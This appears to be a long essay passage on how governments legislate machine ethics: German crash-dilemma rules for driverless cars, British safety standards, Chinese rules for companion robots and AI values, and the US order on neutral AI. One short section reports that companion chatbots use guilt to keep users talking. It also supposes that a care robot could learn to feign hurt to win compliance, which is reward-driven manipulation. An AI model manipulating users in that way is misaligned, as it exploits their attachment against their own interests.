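The ban on offsetting lives comes from a court case about hijacked planes. In 2005, a new Aviation Security Act allowed the German air force to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down on 15 February 2006. The court reasoned that if the state killed the passengers to save people on the ground, it would treat the passengers as mere objects of a rescue operation. That would violate their human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares inviolable. The court applied this reasoning even to passengers who would probably have died within minutes anyway, because the constitution protects life equally, however little of it remains.

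This ruling limits what voting can settle in Germany. Waldron answered the sceptics that a legislature may choose among values because the losers can campaign to reverse its choice. But the Basic Law forbids any amendment that would weaken Article 1's guarantee of human dignity. If that guarantee rules out a program that sacrifices one person for five, no majority in parliament can introduce it.

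It is less clear that dignity rules out programming cars to minimise the number of victims, and the Ethics Commission argued both sides. It noted that when a programmer writes crash software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is at that point in everyone's interest, including the people it eventually kills. The members compared this with compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer but injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. On this reasoning, a program that minimises the number of victims need not violate anyone's dignity.

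But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It called the individual "sacrosanct" and classed every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. In the next paragraph, it allowed a possible exception when several people are already in immediate danger, where it seemed reasonable to choose the action that would lead to the fewest deaths. The members could not agree about this and recommended further study.

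The exception depends on who was already in danger. Suppose a car without brakes is heading for three people, and steering slightly would make it hit only one of them. That person was going to be hit anyway, so steering harms nobody who was safe. If the car instead mounts the pavement and kills a man waiting for a bus, it saves three people by killing someone who was in no danger. The exception seems to cover the first manoeuvre but not the second. Even the first is legally uncertain, because the court gave the airline passengers full protection although they were going to die anyway.

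### The statute and the decree

The federal government sent parliament its bill in March 2021 (the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021)), and parliament passed it that summer with few changes. Under Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, a driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. In paraphrase:

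- (a) It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If the car cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, the system takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- (c) If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system does not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

Clause (a) is a very loose performance standard. Clause (b) follows Rule 7. Clause (c) follows the first part of Rule 9 and works more like a design standard, because it forbids a feature. If a maker has written the crash software by hand, an inspector can look for a line of code that uses the victim's age, much as they could look for a food mixer on a care robot. A neural network might favour children without containing any such line, so the inspector would have to test it instead.

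Parliament left out the rest of Rule 9. The statute neither forbids offsetting lives against one another nor requires a car to save as many people as possible.

The transport ministry added detail the next year in a decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). If a car can avoid a collision dangerous to its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. Lando Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a detailed legal study of the German act, reports that people call this the "Mercedes rule". The name refers to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

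These rules are enforceable. A maker needs a permit from the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, and must declare that its vehicle meets the requirements. The authority can inspect approved vehicles at any time and demand access to their software and algorithms. If a vehicle no longer complies with Section 1e(2), the authority must revoke the permit. The first check is the weak point, because the federal government said that where nobody could yet test a technical requirement, the maker's own declaration would be enough for a transitional period.

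The Andersons would want a human to decide the disputed cases, and the German law requires a human supervisor who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. If a traffic light is stuck on red, for example, the supervisor can let the car go through. But the car has to handle sudden events alone, because there is no time to consult the supervisor. The car must also refuse an order from its supervisor that would endanger people. If the supervisor tells a shuttle to pull out around a parked van and the shuttle detects a cyclist coming, it must stay put.

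### One brake failure, four choices

Suppose the brakes of a driverless shuttle fail on a hill, and it can steer in only two directions. The German rules treat four versions of this case very differently:

| The shuttle must hit | Rule that applies | What the rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| A wall or a pedestrian, with nobody on board | Human life has the highest priority | It must hit the wall |
| A child or an old man | No weighing by personal characteristics | Age must not decide, but the rule doesn't specify what should |
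| A wall, killing its passenger, or a pedestrian | People outside must not rank below occupants | It must not favour the passenger |
| One person or five | Avoid and reduce harm | Disputed |

Few people, if any, would protect the wall over a person, so lawmakers seem able to give the first answer without imposing a morality, which sceptics thought impossible for answers of this kind. The Moral Machine's players would presumably agree with the answer, since they wanted cars to spare humans before pets.

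In the second case, the law does take a side in the moral disagreement. Most players in that survey wanted to save the young, but German makers may not build that preference into a car, even on the grounds that a child has more to lose than a man of eighty. The maker could still have the shuttle stay on course or choose at random.

The third case is more complicated because "not below" allows the maker either to rank the passenger and the pedestrian equally or to put the pedestrian first. On the ethical knob of Contissa and colleagues, where x is the weight on the passenger's life, the decree would rule out only settings above 0.5. The Ethics Commission was more protective of passengers. It discussed a car on a hillside road that must either drive off a cliff or hit children playing ahead. It thought the state may not impose a duty on a person to sacrifice himself for others, and worried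 that a programmer would be making this most personal of decisions for him. But it also wanted those who create traffic risks not to sacrifice those who don't. In the hillside case, these two principles rule out both options. The decree avoids the contradiction by forbidding only a preference for the passenger.

The rules don't settle the fourth case. One maker could argue that killing one person is less harm than killing five, so clause (a) requires the shuttle to swerve. Another could argue that the constitution forbids offsetting lives, so "reduce harm" can't mean killing one to save five. The decree doesn't resolve this, because it requires a car to swerve to avoid a collision when that endangers nobody, and here swerving endangers the one. The two makers could sell shuttles that do opposite things on the same hill, and each could sincerely declare that its vehicle complies.

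### What counts as a personal characteristic

The scope of clause (c) is unclear, although it looks like the clearest of the three. The Bundesregierung gave age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, but the statute does not define the term. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone who is obeying the law. They find it questionable whether obeying the law in a given situation is a personal characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity, even though Lütge had been a member of the Ethics Commission and should have been well placed to know the intended answer.

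On an ordinary reading, jaywalking isn't a personal feature, because it is something a person does, and the jaywalker could have waited for the green light. The final part of Rule 9 might even support sparing the other pedestrian, if stepping into the traffic counts as creating a risk. But Germany punishes jaywalking with a fine of a few euros, and a car that steers towards the offender imposes a far heavier penalty without a trial. Children are also more likely than adults to run into the road without looking, so a car that gave jaywalkers less protection could kill more children even if it didn't take age into account.

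Noah Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. A car that always minimises harm would hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair to the careful rider. Clause (c) probably doesn't protect him, since a helmet is not much like age or sex, and clause (a) seems to favour hitting him.

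The two clauses conflict directly over age itself. A 70-year-old is about three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in a comparable crash, according to figures Goodall cites. Suppose the shuttle would have a 60% chance of killing an old man and a 20% chance of killing a young woman. Clause (a) favours steering towards the woman, since that causes fewer deaths on average. But the risks differ only because of the man's age, which the car must ignore under clause (c). The most natural solution is to treat (c) as a limit on (a), so that a car reduces harm only by means that don't involve personal characteristics, although more people may die as a result.

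Kirchmair shows that European Union rules from 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles contain similar bans on weighing personal characteristics and on putting occupants first. Under these rules, a car's strategy for avoiding crashes should also take account of how vulnerable road users are. This need not contradict the ban on weighing personal characteristics, which applies only once the car can no longer avoid endangering someone. Before then, a car can slow down near a school because children are unpredictable, as German traffic law already requires of human drivers. But engineers have to decide at what point the car must stop taking into account that someone is a child.

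For now, clause (c) places very little burden on makers. Kirchmair points out that no car can reliably detect a stranger's profession or origin, and that image recognition still makes basic mistakes, as when one system took a green apple for an iPod because of the label stuck on it. Legislators can easily ban features that nobody can yet build, which may be a reason to pass such a ban early.

### Whether the law should have settled the numbers

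Kirchmair thinks parliament was wrong to leave open whether a car should save one person or five. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life. If the law doesn't decide what a car does when its brakes fail, the maker will. He considers companies unfit to decide this, and expects them to avoid the subject if they can, because talking about dilemmas doesn't help them sell cars. Doing nothing also needs a justification, because a shuttle that stays on course lets five people die when it could have saved them.

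He also denies that the aircraft ruling settles the matter. When an air force shoots down a plane, it deliberately kills particular people who are almost certain to die. Crash software usually compares probabilities, such as a 30% risk to one group and a 50% risk to another. Road users also all share the dangers of the road, unlike airline passengers and the spectators in a stadium below. So they could ask which rule they would prefer if they did not know where they would be standing. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people on the hill has a five in six chance of dying if the shuttle stays on course and a one in six chance if it swerves.

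Kirchmair adds that other areas of law take the number of lives into account. Courts treat genocide as worse than a single murder, and the laws of war compare the number of civilian deaths with the military advantage. The European Court of Human Rights also accepted Russia's use of gas against hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre, even though the gas endangered the hostages, because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered. He concludes that the European Convention on Human Rights neither requires nor forbids a program that saves the larger group, but that the duty to protect life may favour such a program.

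The calculation about the six people has the same weakness as Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting, because people who are usually alone would bear more of the risk. The commission's condition was that a program must lower everyone's risk equally, and a rule that saves the larger group doesn't quite do that. Such a rule probably comes close enough for most people, because they are sometimes alone and sometimes with others.

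Kriebitz and colleagues also think the state should answer the question, but they expect a different answer. They find it plausible that the act follows Kant, given the aircraft ruling and the commission's ban on offsetting. Kirchmair finds no such ban in the act. A maker's lawyers can't be sure whether the law forbids swerving when specialists disagree about it.

The Bundesregierung defended the gap when it presented the bill. It argued that nobody can draw up a complete list of dilemmas, so a law that tried to decide them one by one would always have holes. An abstract rule could at least set limits for programmers. This is a reasonable argument against a list of a thousand crashes, but it doesn't explain why parliament left out a general rule about numbers, which would have been as abstract as the rule about age. For example:

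> If every available manoeuvre endangers human life, the vehicle must choose the one with the lowest expected number of deaths.

A better defence is that a legislature may settle the questions it can and leave the rest open. Supporters of the German clauses didn't need to share a moral theory, so the clauses are an example of what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept that a pedestrian matters more than a wall. If the government had insisted on a rule about whether to save the greater number, it might have lost that support, or the Constitutional Court might have struck the rule down. The whole project could also have stalled over a type of crash that hardly ever happens. Surveys find wide public support for saving more people, but this would not have helped in a court that doesn't let majorities override human dignity.

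This defence is persuasive for parliament but less so for the people on the hill, because each carmaker will fill the gap in private, and its engineers may not realise they have done so. A process requirement would deal with much of this. Parliament could oblige each maker to publish how its cars respond when they must endanger one group or another. The authority can already demand the software, so the requirement would mainly prevent makers from hiding this information from the public.

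Makers also need to know whether they will be liable. The Ethics Commission considered this because it had classed every killing by an automated car as a wrong, and it compared crash software with airbags. If an airbag malfunctions and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to reduce the risk. Under this reasoning, a maker is protected if its software fails despite careful work, but the reasoning is less helpful to a maker whose software worked as intended and steered the car into one person to save several.

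### Risk in ordinary driving

Some writers think this discussion concentrates on the wrong cases. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that real driving differs from the trolley problem, a puzzle in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Drivers don't know the outcomes for certain and deal with risks continuously rather than in a single choice. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, summarise their proposal as sharing risk fairly among road users instead of writing rules about whom to sacrifice.

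Goodall, a transport engineer, makes the same case in more practical terms. A car might estimate a 90% chance that it has detected a pedestrian and a 70% chance that, if so, she will run into the road. The chance of a pedestrian running into the road is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. To decide whether to change lanes, the car also has to estimate how bad each possible crash would be. Engineers define risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, so the car can add up the risks of each manoeuvre and choose the one with the lowest total.

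One of Goodall's examples comes from a patent. A self-driving car in the middle lane has a lorry on its left and a small car on its right. It moves slightly to the right because a crash with the lorry would be worse. The figures below are invented and are for every billion times this happens. For simplicity, they assume that crashes with the lorry kill only people in the self-driving car, and that crashes with the small car kill only people in the small car.

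| | Centre of the lane | Closer to the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the lorry × deaths per crash | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Crashes with the small car × deaths per crash | 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 | 7 × 0.02 = 0.14 |
| Total expected deaths | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Moving over prevents a net 0.14 deaths per billion times it is done, so a car that minimises total risk will do it. But it raises the risk to the people in the small car by 75% without their being asked. If self-driving cars did this 100 billion times a year, about 20 fewer of their own passengers would die, and about six more people in small cars would die. This offsets some lives against others, even though no car chose a victim and no investigator could identify the six additional people killed.

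The commission's comparison with vaccination does not justify this change in lane position, because the change doesn't lower everyone's risk. A defender could reply that people in small cars gain more from self-driving cars in other ways, such as from cars that don't drive drunk. That may well be true, but the justification would then depend on the cars' overall effect on risk, not on the lane position. Goodall suggests that the public might accept such behaviour if makers explained how their software distributes risk. He also warns about unintended discrimination. If small cars are cheaper, poorer people would bear more of the risk, and clause (c) would not obviously help them, since owning a small car isn't a personal characteristic in the way age is.

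The calculation also shows a weakness in the Mercedes rule. Suppose the self-driving car moves even further right, so that it has one crash with the lorry and 13 with the small car. Its own passengers are then safest, at 0.10 deaths, but the total rises from 0.34 to 0.36. A maker that chose this position would be putting its customers first. Yet the rule applies only when a car cannot avoid a collision without endangering others, and a car on a quiet motorway is not about to collide with anything. The maker might therefore comply with the rule in emergencies, such as brake failure, and still favour its passengers in everyday driving.

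German law addresses ordinary risk in part. The decree requires a car to detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to everyone affected, and choose a manoeuvre that fits the result, all within the limits of clauses (a) to (c). But it contains no figure for how much extra risk to a small car is acceptable to protect a passenger from a lorry. Kirchmair thinks lawmakers who want to guide software will have to put numbers in the law.

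Treating everything as risk also has problems. Goodall notes that American officials valued preventing one death at $9.4 million when deciding on safety improvements, but that this doesn't entitle anyone to kill a person by paying that amount. He suggests that the weight on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. That fits the common feeling that shooting down an airliner is different in kind from driving 30 centimetres further to the right. But someone must then decide how steeply the weight rises, and so at what point putting a person at risk counts as sacrificing them.

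The German clauses still have a use despite this objection, because brakes sometimes fail and makers have to program some response. But the decisions that will affect the most people are about lane positions and following distances, where the law gives makers the least guidance.

### The British alternative

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles and has no list of ethical clauses. The principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without such cars. The Act relies on a standard that British courts have applied to human drivers for decades in cases of careless and dangerous driving.

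This works well for everyday risks. A maker deciding how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist can look at what careful drivers do and at the Highway Code, which recommends at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 miles an hour. Generations of drivers, instructors and judges have already worked out a tolerable compromise, so nobody has to multiply probabilities by deaths.

The British standard gives much less guidance than the German one in the hill case. Careful and competent drivers whose brakes fail have only a second or two, and they react by instinct. Courts make allowances for this, so past cases don't establish whom such a driver ought to hit. A British maker who programmed a car to spare the child would not clearly violate the standard, since many careful drivers would try to do the same, but doing so in Germany would break the law.

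A comparison with human drivers also doesn't settle who should benefit from the extra safety. Suppose self-driving cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, but deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 15. The cars may be safer on average than careful drivers, but the cyclists would still have a complaint. Ministers could address this in their statement of principles, but they would then be writing an ethical rule about whose safety counts, much as Germany did.

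### Where the two laws stand in 2026

Parliament amended the decree in May 2026, but Germany has kept its rules, including the one about occupants. Few driverless cars have operated under them in regular service, however. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, complains that the step from testing to regular operation has stalled while other countries move faster, and calls for rules that are more practical and cheaper to follow. An industry association can be expected to want such changes, but the delay it describes suggests that the law is not putting Germany ahead as intended.

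The British government announced in 2025 that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

There is no well-known case in which the German authority refused or revoked a permit on ethical grounds. With regular operation stalled, it has had few occasions to. The government told the Bundestag that a permit covers a vehicle rather than a project. One refusal would therefore affect every operator that wanted to use that vehicle. An official would need strong evidence to refuse or revoke a permit, and a maker's declaration and driving tests are unlikely to provide it. The evidence is more likely to come from a crash, when investigators can read the car's recorded data and a court has to decide what "reduce harm" meant.

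## China's rules for humanoid robots and companion AI as a test of whose values count

The German clauses apply mainly to the last seconds before a crash. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants to regulate how a robot behaves in someone's home for years, and how attached its owner becomes to it. On 2 December 2026, it proposed a mandatory national standard called "Humanoid robots: ethical design requirements". Almost anyone would accept some of the planned requirements, but others depend on how officials think people should live.

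### A plan to write a standard

The ministry has not adopted the standard. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry asked for comments on a plan to draft it and gave the public from 3 to 9 December to respond. At the same time, the ministry asked about eight other mandatory standards for humanoid robots, such as those on electrical and mechanical safety. The drafters can still change the ethics clauses, and China's rules for mandatory standards require at least 60 days of comment on the draft itself.

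If the ministry completes this mandatory standard, China's standardisation law will prohibit anyone from making, selling or importing a product that fails it. This would create the kind of legal duty on ethical behaviour that South Korea never enacted. The ministry believes that no foreign government or international organisation has anything similar, according to Entre Líneas' *¿Hacer match con un androide?* (2026), a Mexican reprint of a CNN report.

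The law allows mandatory standards only for certain purposes, such as protecting health, safety and national security. The clauses on emotion fit those purposes badly, because becoming too attached to a robot doesn't injure anyone. But the law also allows standards that meet the basic needs of "economic and social management", which is broad enough to cover almost any concern officials have.

Robot makers are helping to write the rules. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the drafters. Unitree and AgiBot also each supply a deputy chairman of MIIT's technical committee on humanoid robots, according to the ministry's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

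Makers know what their robots can do and what each safeguard would cost, but they also have products to protect. In June 2026, UBTech launched a life-sized companion robot for emotional support, whose top version costs 990,000 yuan, or about $137,000 (Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026)). UBTech is therefore helping to decide how much emotional support is too much while also selling it. Carmakers' managers also sat on the German ethics commission, but an elected parliament chose which of its recommendations to adopt.

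### Which clauses an inspector could test

The planned requirements differ a good deal in how much they leave to an inspector's opinion:

| Planned requirement | A possible test | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant notice that the machine is a robot | Switch it on and watch for the notice | Very little |
| A tamper-proof identifier | Try to alter or copy it | Very little |
| Encrypted biometric data, deletion on time, permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped | Examine the storage | How long the robot may keep each kind of data |
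| One-touch switch for emotional mode | Press it | Which behaviour counts as emotional |
| User confirmation before intimate contact | Stage the contact and see whether the robot asks | What is intimate, and whether the user understands |
| No inducement of emotional dependence | Compare how users respond to different designs | When attachment becomes dependence |
| Limits on excessive emotional companionship | None until someone defines "excessive" | Nearly everything |

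Most of these clauses are design standards, and the easiest also have the widest support. The notice and the identifier, for example, would implement two of the British principles of robotics. MIIT had already proposed standard identifiers for humanoids in August 2026, in a plan for at least 100 standards by 2028 (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)).

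Nancy Dai, who studies human-AI interaction at City University of Hong Kong, told CNN that the clause on intimate contact addresses something largely missing from people's everyday encounters with AI until now. The clause would matter most in care. A robot that lifts an old woman out of the bath would have to ask her first, and an inspector could easily check that it did. But if she has dementia and says yes to everything, the robot would pass the check without obtaining consent that a nurse would recognise.

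The emotional switch is also hard to apply in some homes. If the woman presses it and the robot still remarks that she looks tired, it is unclear whether that is emotion or ordinary care. The maker also needs to know who may press the switch, because her son might want the robot to be less charming so that she will phone him more.

The ban on inducing dependence could become fairly precise, because some of the behaviour it targets is easy to recognise. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. More than a third of the chatbots' replies used tactics such as guilt to keep the user talking. A drafter could forbid that directly:

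> When a user says she wants to end a conversation, the robot must not plead with her, express distress or offer her a reward for staying.

An inspector could test compliance by saying goodbye to the robot 500 times and counting the violations. A woman who enjoys the robot's company probably wouldn't miss anything the rule took away.

"Excessive emotional companionship" is much harder to define. The obvious measure is time, but a limit of two hours a day would stop a robot from reading novels to a bedridden woman all afternoon, and would permit a student to spend an hour every evening with a robot instead of his friends. The drafters could use a psychological questionnaire, but they would still have to choose the score at which attachment becomes excessive. People who agree on every fact about a person may still disagree about whether her contented attachment to a machine is bad for her at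 all, because the answer depends on what makes a life good.

According to Stan, the ministry says that distorted emotional bonds between humans and robots threaten human dignity. The German court that ruled on hijacked aircraft relied on dignity to protect people from being used by the state, whereas the ministry's proposal relies on it to justify state limits on an adult's own attachments. The word is as ambiguous as "harm", so a law that simply required robots to respect human dignity could support either use.

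Researchers and Chinese internet users suspect a different motive, according to Entre Líneas. Marriages and births are falling in China, and they think officials may be wary of anything that makes single life too comfortable. If so, the clause would serve the state's interest in population growth as well as the user's own interests. A user might accept a limit that protects her from manipulation but resent the same limit if it were meant to push her towards marriage.

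### Guidelines for researchers

Two days before MIIT's proposal, the Ministry of Science and Technology published separate ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots. The guidelines are not binding by themselves. 谷 (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, reports that research institutions and researchers are to use them for "reference".

The guidelines may still have some indirect force. China issued a trial regulation on ethics reviews for AI in April 2026. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, an earlier draft translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), required companies and universities that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or pay for an outside one. A committee that has to judge a companion robot will probably consult the guidelines, and a researcher who ignored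 them would have to explain why. According to CSET's summary of the draft, committees also had to confirm that the technology would not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party, so their reviews would cover political loyalty as well as patients' safety.

*我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026) reports that, under China's ethical guidelines, developers of companion robots must not optimise them for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. Developers should also assess how hard it will be for users to leave, and give users a way to end the relationship.

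A regulator could turn the rule on optimisation into a binding clause more easily than a ban on excessive companionship. An inspector could check whether the formula the maker used to reward the robot during training includes minutes of use, without having to decide how much affection is healthy. But the maker could reward something closely related, such as subscription renewals, and the robot might still learn to cling to people. Even a care robot rewarded only for getting an old woman to take her heart tablet could learn that she takes it more often when the robot seems hurt by a refusal. An inspector would therefore have to test the robot's behaviour as well as read the formula.

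The guidelines do not settle what the robot should do when she refuses. Their first principle includes both improving human well-being and protecting people's freedom to decide, which conflict here. 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, quotes Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, who explains that the principle puts human safety before technical efficiency. That is reasonable, and few people would have put efficiency first, but it leaves open the contested question of whether her safety comes before her freedom.

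Gong Ke, a member of the committee behind the guidelines, told 刘 that to follow them, developers should build risk assessment, lawful handling of data and human supervision into the whole development process, and keep records that auditors can check. A careful company could meet these process requirements whichever answer it chose for the tablet.

### How companies comply with "socialist core values"

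China's measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are binding rules for software that imitates a human personality and forms emotional relationships with users. They require providers to respect social morality, and they forbid content that violates "socialist core values". A companion chatbot is the typical case, but the same software could also speak through a robot.

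The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the measures in December 2025, and the final version kept its requirement to respect social morality. The draft also mentioned socialist core values in a clause on training data. The rules for children became stricter. The draft would have let a child use an emotional companion with a guardian's consent, but the final measures bar minors from having virtual partners, as Entre Líneas notes. Most parents in any country would probably support that change.

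China's official list of socialist core values has twelve items: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. A Swedish liberal could endorse most of these words, but not everything Chinese officials mean by them. The list alone would give an engineer no more guidance than an instruction to build an ethical robot.

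Chinese regulators dealt with this by adding tests. In 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published security requirements for generative AI, which later became the basis for a national standard. Under the heading of content that violates socialist core values, they list concrete offences, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism and spreading false information. A company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these and other risks, then check its model as follows:

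- It puts at least 1,000 questions from the bank to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

With samples of this size, the model can give up to 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, but no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The last limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

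So a government can turn even a very contested phrase into a performance standard with a pass mark. This is strong evidence against the view that values are too vague to write into law. But the pass mark depends on what counts as "acceptable". The company writes the questions, and its staff grade the answers by guessing what officials would think. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested companies' models with their own questions. A company that faces a penalty for permitting too much, but little risk for being too strict, will tend to be cautious wherever the rules are unclear.

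The clause on social morality is an example. Gay relationships are legal in China, but officials have often removed them from television and films. A maker asked to build a male companion for a gay man has no threshold to check and cannot be sure an official will agree with its reading of social morality, so it may decide not to build one. The man would then lose an option that no law clearly forbids, and he would have no decision to appeal.

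### The American order on neutral AI

The United States has also tried to control the values in AI, though mainly through what its government buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", telling federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete. It must also be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

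The order doesn't apply to models that companies sell to private customers. It would cover the language model in a care robot if a federal veterans' hospital bought the robot, but not if a veteran bought the same robot for his home.

"Neutral" is no clearer than "social morality". The only dogma the order names is one that Trump's opponents are much more likely to support, and the order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Someone who thinks systemic racism is a well-documented fact will see a conflict between the principles of truthfulness and neutrality, because a model that leaves it out would be neutral in the order's sense but not truthful. Supporters of the order reply that companies had already put their politics into their products. They cite an image generator that drew America's founders as people of other races, which is hard to defend as historically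 accurate.

A maker can partly test a model for neutrality with paired requests, such as one for a letter supporting stricter abortion laws and one for a letter opposing them. It then compares how willing the model was to help and how good the letters are. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. The method works well for disputes about values, but less well for disputes about facts. A model that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would pass, but it would be misleading if it presented the evidence as evenly balanced.

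The order mostly requires documents. Companies can comply by disclosing their instructions to the model, their evaluations and similar material, generally without handing over the model's weights. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Under the guidance, a seller must provide an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, help for users and a way to report biased answers. Contracts must also make the seller pay to remove the model if the agency cancels because the seller broke the rules and failed to fix the problem. Because Trump acted by executive order, a later president could revoke the order without asking Congress.

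### Whether one robot could satisfy both governments

Suppose a company sells the same care robot to families in Beijing and to a veterans' hospital in Chicago. Most of the robot's work would conflict with neither government's values. In both places, it can say that it is a machine, encrypt its data and ask before washing a patient. Neither the Chinese measures' demand for social morality nor the American demand for neutrality determines how often it should ask a patient about a pill they have refused.

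Rules on companion AI can also differ in detail and still be compatible. China's draft of December 2025 proposed reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, while New York requires companion services to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. A robot that gave both reminders every two hours would comply with both rules.

The conflict begins when a patient asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. The army's killing of protesters is among the most heavily censored subjects in China, so in Beijing the company would expect officials to want a refusal. In Chicago, a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the order's requirement to answer factual questions truthfully, so the company could not safely give the same response in both cities.

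The company could give the robot different software in each country. The American order covers only what agencies buy, and the Chinese measures cover services to the public in China, so neither requires the robot to behave the same way everywhere. Engineers can also change a model's political behaviour after training. In 2025, the American company Perplexity took an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked with experts to identify about 300 censored topics, and retrained it to answer questions about them.

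If a company doesn't do this, its product can spread one country's values to other countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. A small robot maker in Brazil that builds on such a model because it is cheap may unknowingly bring those values into its customers' homes.

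Even separate versions leave some cases open. If a woman from Beijing takes her robot to visit her daughter in Chicago, the American order doesn't apply because no agency bought the robot. The company has to decide whether the robot should answer her question about 1989. It might keep the Chinese version because she is a Chinese customer, or switch because she is in a country where the answer is legal. Either way, the company makes a choice that governments had tried to take away from it.

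The American order also makes an exception that lets developers build an ideological judgement into a model's answers if the judgement is "readily accessible to the end user". Read literally, this might allow a company to sell an agency a model that favours socialist values, as long as the company said so clearly. The model would still have to be truthful, and security rules would probably exclude it anyway. But the exception shows that the order relies partly on disclosure, which a company can provide whatever its values are.

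### Whether a state may choose

China's tests and America's contracts both show that governments can impose contested values on machines. Supporters of a legal duty could reasonably take this as proof that the duty is practical. Critics reply that they always accepted that a state could do this, but feared it would use the power to put official opinions into machines that people live with, as the Chinese measures do.

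The best argument for letting a state decide how affectionate robots may be is that UBTech and its competitors will otherwise decide, and they earn more from customers who can't bear to part with their robots. Competition adds pressure, because a maker whose robot lets people leave may lose business to one whose robot begs them to stay, even if both makers would prefer that neither robot begged. A rule that binds every maker removes that pressure, much as a mandatory setting would for Anna and Ben's cars.

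Waldron's defence of majority decisions would add to this argument in a democracy, but it gives the Chinese government little support because it depends on the losers having had an equal vote. Chinese citizens can't vote the ruling party out, and the public had a week to comment on the plan for the ethics standard. If a woman values her robot's company more than the ministry thinks she should, she can comment, but she can't campaign for a party that would change the rule.

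The American order has a better claim, since voters chose the president who signed it and can choose another. But Congress never debated his definition of neutrality, so Waldron's argument supports the order only in part. A stronger defence of the order is that any customer may decide what to buy, just as a hospital can refuse to buy a preachy robot without silencing anyone. This defence weakens if companies change the models they sell to everyone to keep a government contract, because private customers would then be subject to the government's preferences without being asked.

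American courts would probably limit a broader rule. In 2024, the Supreme Court reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a state may not make private platforms change which posts they show merely to achieve what it considers a better balance. If that protection extends to what a company trains its model to say, Congress couldn't simply require every chatbot to be neutral. China's constitution also mentions freedom of speech, but Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating it. Users there have fewer ways to resist an official's reading of a vague word, so the same word is more dangerous in Chinese law.

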